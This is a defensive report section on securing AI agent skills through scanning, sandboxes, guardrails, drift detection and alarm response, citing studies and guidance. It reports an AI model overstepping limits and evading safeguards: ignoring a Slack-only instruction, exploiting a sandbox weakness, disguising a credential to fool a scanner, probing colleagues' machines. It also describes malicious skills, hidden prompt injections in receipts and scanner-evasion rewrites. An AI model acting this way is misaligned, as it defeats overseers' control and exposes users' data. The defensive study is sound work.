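Both mechanisms miss a variant of the steady malice case in which the skill has always sent copies of everyone's expenses to a dishonest colleague. The guardrail allows the copies because the address is inside the company, and drift detection finds no change because the skill was already sending them when the company approved it. To catch this, someone would have had to read the skill before approving it and ask why that colleague needed that information.

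## Combining the two in layered defence

Reading a skill before approving it can be one layer of defence in depth, which uses several safeguards so that harm occurs only if more than one fails. This works best when the safeguards fail for different reasons.

### The layers in order of time

| When | Layer | Example with the expense skill | What can still get through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before installation | Scanning and review | Rejects a version whose script copies saved passwords | Anything the skill fetches later |
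| Start of a session | Permissions and sandbox | Limit the skill to the trip folder, the rate service and the mail tool | Misuse of the mail tool |
| Each tool call | Guardrail | Blocks an email to an outside address | An email to a dishonest colleague |
| After many calls or runs | Drift detection | Raises an alarm when the agent sends much more mail than before | The first harmful emails |
| After an alarm | Response | Withdraws the mail permission and restores the last approved version | Data that has already left the company |

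Some drift checks, such as hash checks, run earlier than the table shows.

A sandbox is an isolated environment that limits which files, programs and network addresses a script can reach. Skills need one because they often don't declare everything they can do. Pandey, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Maliciousness*, examined 6,309 skills from two hubs and found evidence that half could run shell commands, 31% could send data over the network and 13% could read credentials. Of the 6,061 skills with a readable header, only 770 listed any tools there, and 59% of those lists left out something the skill could do. A language model inferred the capabilities from each skill's files, so some of these mismatches may be the model's errors.

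Even an accurate list of tools in a skill's header would not restrict a script once it starts. Pandey and colleagues also note that in at least one major agent, listing a tool there removes its confirmation prompt but leaves every other tool available. A company should therefore set the sandbox's limits from its own review of the skill's files.

### Scanning before installation

Static scanners read a skill's files without running them, while dynamic scanners run the skill and examine what the agent does. *Runtime Skill Audit* (Lan and Xiao, 2026) presents RSA, a dynamic scanner for OpenClaw skills. A language model first identifies the files, tools and stored data that a skill might use, then writes plausible requests that would make the agent use them. For a skill that organises files, the test folder might contain a fake credentials file. The agent carries out the requests in a sandbox,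 and a model judges the recorded trajectory.

They compared RSA with static scanners on 50 malicious and 50 harmless skills. Four of the results were:

| Scanner | Malicious skills caught | Harmless skills flagged | Correct verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aguara | 64% | 14% | 75% |
| SkillScanner, default settings | 70% | 12% | 77% |
| SkillScanner with a model as judge | 98% | 90% | 54% |
| RSA | 88% | 8% | 90% |

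RSA's 8% is four skills out of 50, which is compatible with a true false positive rate anywhere from about 2% to 19%.

The researchers then rewrote 20 of the malicious skills over several rounds, each time keeping the version that best evaded the static scanners. SkillScanner caught all 20 originals but none after one round, and Aguara caught none after two. RSA still caught 19 or 20 in every round. This is good evidence against relying on static scanners alone, but weaker evidence of how RSA would do against attackers who tuned their skills to evade it.

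Such an attacker could write a skill that behaves well until a certain date or until it finds a particular file. Lan and Xiao acknowledge that a skill can pass their tests and still respond badly to inputs they did not try. RSA would probably also have cleared Air Security's skill, whose payload appeared only after review. *SKILLLITE*, by Ou, Deng and colleagues (2026), describes a static scanner and explicitly excludes behaviour that appears only when a skill runs.

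In RSA's main worked example, a skill claimed to tidy up reports, but its script pieced together the location of the agent's credentials file and prepared to send the file to a remote server. The agent read the script and refused to run it. RSA correctly labelled the skill malicious, but on evidence that a static scanner could also have found.

### How well the hubs' scanners work

Yang, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Detectors Guarding Agent Skill Hubs*, tested six scanners, including four that public hubs use. The paper's tables cover 886 malicious and 591 harmless skills, although its abstract gives a total of only 1,147. The researchers ran each model-based scanner with three language models. The table shows one result for each of five scanners:

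| Scanner and model | Used by a hub | Malicious skills missed | Harmless skills flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| ClawHub's own fixed rules | Yes | 92.6% | 0% |
| AI-Infra-Guard, GPT-5.4 | Yes | 13.9% | 8.5% |
| skillspector, GPT-5.4 | Yes | 5.8% | 22.2% |
| skill-scanner, Qwen3.6 | Yes | 4.9% | 17.8% |
| skill-vetter, Qwen3.6 | No | 7.0% | 6.3% |

ClawHub's rules can also mark a skill as suspicious, which the study counted as a pass. ClawHub also runs skillspector and AI-Infra-Guard, so its users do not depend on those rules alone.

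The scanner with the best balance, skill-vetter, would still produce mostly false alarms on a real hub. If one skill in 630 is malicious, as Liu and colleagues found, it would flag more than 40 harmless skills for each malicious one. Warnings are already too common to be much help. Yang and colleagues collected skillspector's reports on 84,560 ClawHub skills, and it advised against installing 45.8% of them.

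Many false alarms occurred because scanners did not account for a skill's purpose. One skill places phone calls through an online service, and a scanner blocked it for sending its API key to the service that had issued the key.

In 64 to 90% of their misses, depending on the scanner, the model-based scanners found the malicious part but did not block the skill. Across the runs with all three models, skill-vetter missed 177 malicious skills. In 92 of these cases, it dismissed the danger because the folder contained no code to carry out the harmful instructions. ClawHavoc's skills relied on this arrangement, with the malware at a link outside the folder. In other cases, skill-vetter recommended installing the skill only if the user first removed a dangerous step. An automated hub would have to treat that recommendation as either a pass or a block.

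Recall also depended heavily on the test set. On SkillSafetyBench, which was not used in the main study, skill-vetter with Qwen3.6 missed an average of 109 out of 154 malicious skills, or 71%. With better instructions, GPT-5.4's misses there fell from 52 to 32, but Qwen3.6's rose slightly, to 114.

A scanner's owner can reduce false alarms by accepting more misses. *SkillGate*, by Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026), describes a gateway that checks skills before an agent installs them. (SkillGate is unrelated to either SkillGuard.) The gateway searches each skill for 530 suspicious patterns and sends only the matching passages to a language model. In a test on 1,650 skills, it flagged 1.13% of the harmless ones and caught 76.9% of the malicious ones. The test assumed that attackers did not know the patterns. An attacker who did could write a skill that matches none of them, and by default the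 gateway would not send any of it to the language model.

### When layers multiply protection

Suppose a scanner and a guardrail each miss 10% of malicious skills. If their errors are independent, the guardrail catches 90% of what the scanner missed, and 1% of all malicious skills get past both.

But suppose that 5% of malicious skills use a trick that defeats both checks for the same reason. These skills account for 5 of each check's 10 percentage points of misses. Among the other 95%, each check misses 5 in 95, or 5.3%, and if those errors are independent, both miss 0.3%. In total, about 5.3% of malicious skills get through. More generally, if each check misses a share *m*, and a shared cause accounts for *s* of it, both checks miss

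s + (m − s)² / (1 − s)

Adding a third check with the same weakness barely helps:

| Misses from a shared cause | Two checks both miss | Three checks all miss |
|---|---|---|
| 0 points | 1.0% | 0.1% |
| 1 point | 1.8% | 1.1% |
| 5 points | 5.3% | 5.0% |
| 10 points | 10.0% | 10.0% |

If a shared cause accounts for 5 points, a company would gain far more by reducing it to 1 point than by buying a third check.

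The model is one likely cause of shared failures. If the scanner and the guardrail use models from the same family, both may accept the same excuse for a suspicious step. Using different products does not necessarily solve this. AI-Infra-Guard and skill-vetter come from different developers, but AI-Infra-Guard dismissed findings for lack of executable code 90 times, almost as often as skill-vetter. These counts show that both scanners make the same kind of mistake, but not how often they missed the same skill.

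If a drift detector reads only the guardrail's log, both will miss a file that leaves through a tool the guardrail's hook does not cover. The company's mail server and network equipment keep their own records, which the agent cannot avoid by choosing a different tool.

The third likely cause is a hijacked context. A hidden instruction in a receipt that hijacks the agent may also compromise a guard model that reads it, especially one that runs inside the agent, as SkillSonar does. A fixed rule on recipients avoids this weakness because it does not interpret the receipt.

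Running the same scanner again removes only some of its errors. In three runs with Qwen3.6, AI-Infra-Guard changed its verdict on 64% of the skills in one set collected from real hubs. Blocking a skill if any run flags it would catch some malicious skills that a single run misses, but it would also raise more false alarms. It would still miss malicious skills that the model misjudges every time. Attackers can also exploit an inconsistent scanner by resubmitting a rejected skill until it passes.

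Testing a scanner and a guardrail separately can make the combination look better than it is, even when their failures have no obvious shared cause. Malicious skills that get past the scanner are probably better disguised than average, so the guardrail may miss more than 10% of them. A company can measure this by testing the guardrail only on malicious skills that its scanner has cleared.

False alarms also add up across layers. If two checks each wrongly block 5% of harmless skills, and either can block a skill on its own, together they can wrongly block up to 10% of them.

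### Responding to an alarm

The right response depends on what has changed:

| Alarm | First response | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A file in the skill has changed | Keep using the last approved version while someone reviews the new one | Nobody has approved the new version |
| An address the skill relies on has moved | Pause the skill until someone repairs it | Earlier versions contain the same old address |
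| The model has changed | Require confirmation for every email and rerun the old receipts | Narrower permissions limit the harm while the company tests the new model |
| The agent sends far more mail than before | Require confirmation for every email and read the recent trajectories | The cause could be an attack, a busy month or a new habit |
| The skill has sent data to an outsider | Quarantine the skill, replace any exposed passwords and keep the logs | Restoring an earlier version does not bring the data back |

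Quarantine means keeping a copy of the skill for investigation where no agent can load it.

Rollback restores the skill's folder but not anything the skill changed elsewhere, such as AGENTS.md or the agent's memory. It also removes any security fixes that came with the update.

Most drift alarms are false when bad sessions are rare, so the automatic response to a weak alarm should cause little disruption and be easy to reverse. SkillGate bases its response before installation on both the verdict and its confidence. By default, it blocks skills that its model classifies as malicious with at least 0.7 confidence, quarantines those classified as suspicious with at least 0.5 confidence, and only warns the user about suspicious skills with lower confidence. A drift detector could similarly require confirmation after a weak alarm and stop the skill after a strong one.

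*Governing What You Cannot Observe*, by Marín and Chaudhary (2026), proposes that automatic responses should only tighten restrictions, so that an attacker cannot trick the system into granting more access. In their design, an action goes ahead only if every stage of checking allows it. After signs of drift, the system can lower its limits or, as a last resort, stop the agent. The paper offers no experimental results. An attacker who can trigger alarms could halt the agent, and even without an attacker, a series of false alarms would progressively restrict what it can do. A person therefore needs the authority to restore permissions after an investigation.

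Automatic tightening can also reinforce itself. Marín and Chaudhary describe a loop in which strict thresholds cause more blocks, the system counts the blocks as anomalies, and the anomalies seem to justify the strict thresholds. For example, if a drift alarm leads the company to ban the expense agent from sending mail, the guardrail will block every attempt to send a spreadsheet to finance, and a detector that counts blocks will raise another alarm. To avoid this, the detector should restart its count of blocks when a rule changes.

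### When a guardrail stops firing

A sudden fall in the number of blocks can be as informative as a rise. The agent may have improved or attackers may have lost interest, but the guardrail may also have stopped working. Its script might have crashed, for example, or the mail tool might have been renamed so that the hook no longer matches it.

A month without blocks reveals more when the guardrail usually blocks many calls. If it normally blocks 12 calls a month, and the blocks are independent of each other, a month with none would occur by chance about six times in a million. If it normally blocks two, about one month in seven would have none, so a month without blocks would reveal little.

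Companies whose guardrails rarely block anything need a more direct test of whether they work. The runtime can count the tool calls it carries out or refuses, and the guardrail can count its decisions. If a hook should cover every call, the two counts should match. A company can also have the agent attempt a forbidden but harmless action every morning, such as sending a blank email to an outside address the company owns. If the email arrives, the guardrail is not working.

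### Keeping rules and references up to date

A guardrail can work correctly and still enforce outdated rules. Suppose the expense skill used to upload receipts to an online service that read the amounts, but an update now has a script read them locally. If nobody edits the manifest, the agent can still send data to that service, and an attacker with an account there could use a hidden instruction to make the agent upload receipts to that account. An update may also need a permission that the manifest lacks. The guardrail then blocks legitimate work, and a busy administrator may grant a much broader permission than the skill needs.

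Thresholds also go out of date, which Marín and Chaudhary call "calibration decay". A daily payment limit of 200 euros might suit a company whose employees travel within one country, but block many valid claims after the company opens an office abroad.

If the guardrail's log shows that the skill has not used a permission for three months, that permission is a candidate for removal, unless the company needs it for an annual task. Repeated blocks of the same action, if it seems harmless, suggest that a rule is missing or too strict, though someone should confirm that the action is harmless before adding or changing a rule.

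Whoever approves an update should also reset the drift detector's reference afterwards, because they know which changes to expect and can spot others. The skill's author, the agent and any automatic repair system should not be able to reset it, because each could then hide an unapproved change. If the new version needs more permissions, a second person should agree, especially if the alarms have been interrupting the first person's work.

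The reviewer can replace the file hashes, manifest and environment contracts when approving the update. The behavioural reference has to wait because the new version has no approved runs yet. The company could first run the new version on old receipts in a sandbox, then review its first few weeks of real work before using those runs as the reference. Until then, the old reference can still help spot unexpected changes. If the update only adds a receipt for the traveller, the company would expect more mail but not more file reads.

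The company should keep its old references after replacing them, so that it can still detect slow drift across a series of small approved updates.

### A case from OpenAI

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (20 July 2026) describes how the company withdrew an internal model, added layers of protection and then restored access. The model could work on a problem for very long periods without supervision. OpenAI had given a limited number of employees access and was monitoring its behaviour.

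In one test, OpenAI told the model to post its results only on Slack. The model was working on a public benchmark whose instructions were to submit results to GitHub. It followed those instructions instead, spent about an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox, and opened a public submission. Earlier models had given up when the sandbox stopped them. In another case, a scanner blocked the model's attempt to use a credential, so the model disguised the credential to keep the scanner from recognising it. Each step could look acceptable on its own, but together the steps bypassed a restriction.

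OpenAI paused access and changed several layers. It turned the failures into new tests and trained the model to remember instructions better during long runs. It also added a monitor that checks the whole trajectory for signs that the model is bypassing a user's restriction or a safety boundary. The monitor can pause the session and alert the user, who can resume the work if the alarm is false. This monitor is a guardrail rather than a drift detector because it looks for broken limits, not differences from approved runs.

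To test the new safeguards, OpenAI recreated a small set of situations in which the model had previously misbehaved. The safeguards caught "considerably more" of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged all the ones they missed to be low-severity. It then restored limited access. By the time of the post, several weeks later, it had seen no serious attempt to get around the safeguards.

The post gives no counts, so the size of the improvement is unknown. The test covered situations that OpenAI already knew about, and the model did not always repeat its earlier behaviour in them. "Low severity" also understates some of the misses. In one, the model explored other machines without a good reason and tried to reach some that belonged to other employees. In another, it issued a command that would have ended every process it had permission to stop, and did no damage only because the command timed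 out.

The case is still evidence that pre-release tests and a sandbox are not enough for a persistent agent, since both were in place when the problems occurred. It also leaves open whether the scanner and the trajectory monitor could fail together. When the model disguised the credential, it wrote that it was trying to get around the scanner. If the monitor depends on such statements, it will do worse with a model that does not make them.

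### What official guidance asks for

The best-known guidance comes from OWASP, a non-profit foundation that publishes lists of common software security risks. OWASP (2025) describes its Top 10 for Agentic Applications, released on 9 December 2025, as practical guidance developed with more than 100 experts. The risks include attackers changing an agent's goal, misuse of legitimate tools, compromised components, poisoned memory and agents that depart from their purpose. In *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*, Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario (2025) name a real incident for six of the ten risks.

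In *Agentic Security*, a January 2026 talk hosted by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), one of the list's leaders summarised the recommended defences, which include both mechanisms (Sotiropoulos, 2026). Developers should prevent harm by giving agents narrow tool permissions, running them in sandboxes, requiring approval for individual actions and pinning component versions. They should also log everything and monitor agents to detect harm, watching for drift, unexpected tool use and new communication partners. The talk gives no thresholds or acceptable error rates, so a company still has to choose its own.

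OWASP also has a draft list for skills, which rates malicious skills as a critical risk and "update drift" as a medium one. For update drift, it recommends pinned versions and hash checks. The medium rating is debatable, since the postmark-mcp backdoor arrived in an ordinary update. These measures cover changes to a skill's files, but not a new model or a gradual change in behaviour. OWASP's *Threat Intelligence* page links to an outside set of detection rules whose maintainers consider update drift out of scope for runtime detection, so a company using those rules would need a separate check on its skills' files.

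In its 2023 AI Risk Management Framework, NIST asks organisations to plan how they will monitor deployed AI systems, override them, take them out of service and respond to incidents. The framework applies to AI in general and does not mention skills.

OWASP's lists and NIST's framework are voluntary, though a customer can make them binding in a contract. The EU's AI Act is law and will require providers of high-risk systems to monitor them after sale, but those duties do not apply yet. An agent that only files expenses would probably not count as high-risk anyway. The EU's data protection law already requires a company to secure the personal data in its expense claims. It does not prescribe guardrails or drift detectors, so the company must decide which safeguards suit the risk.
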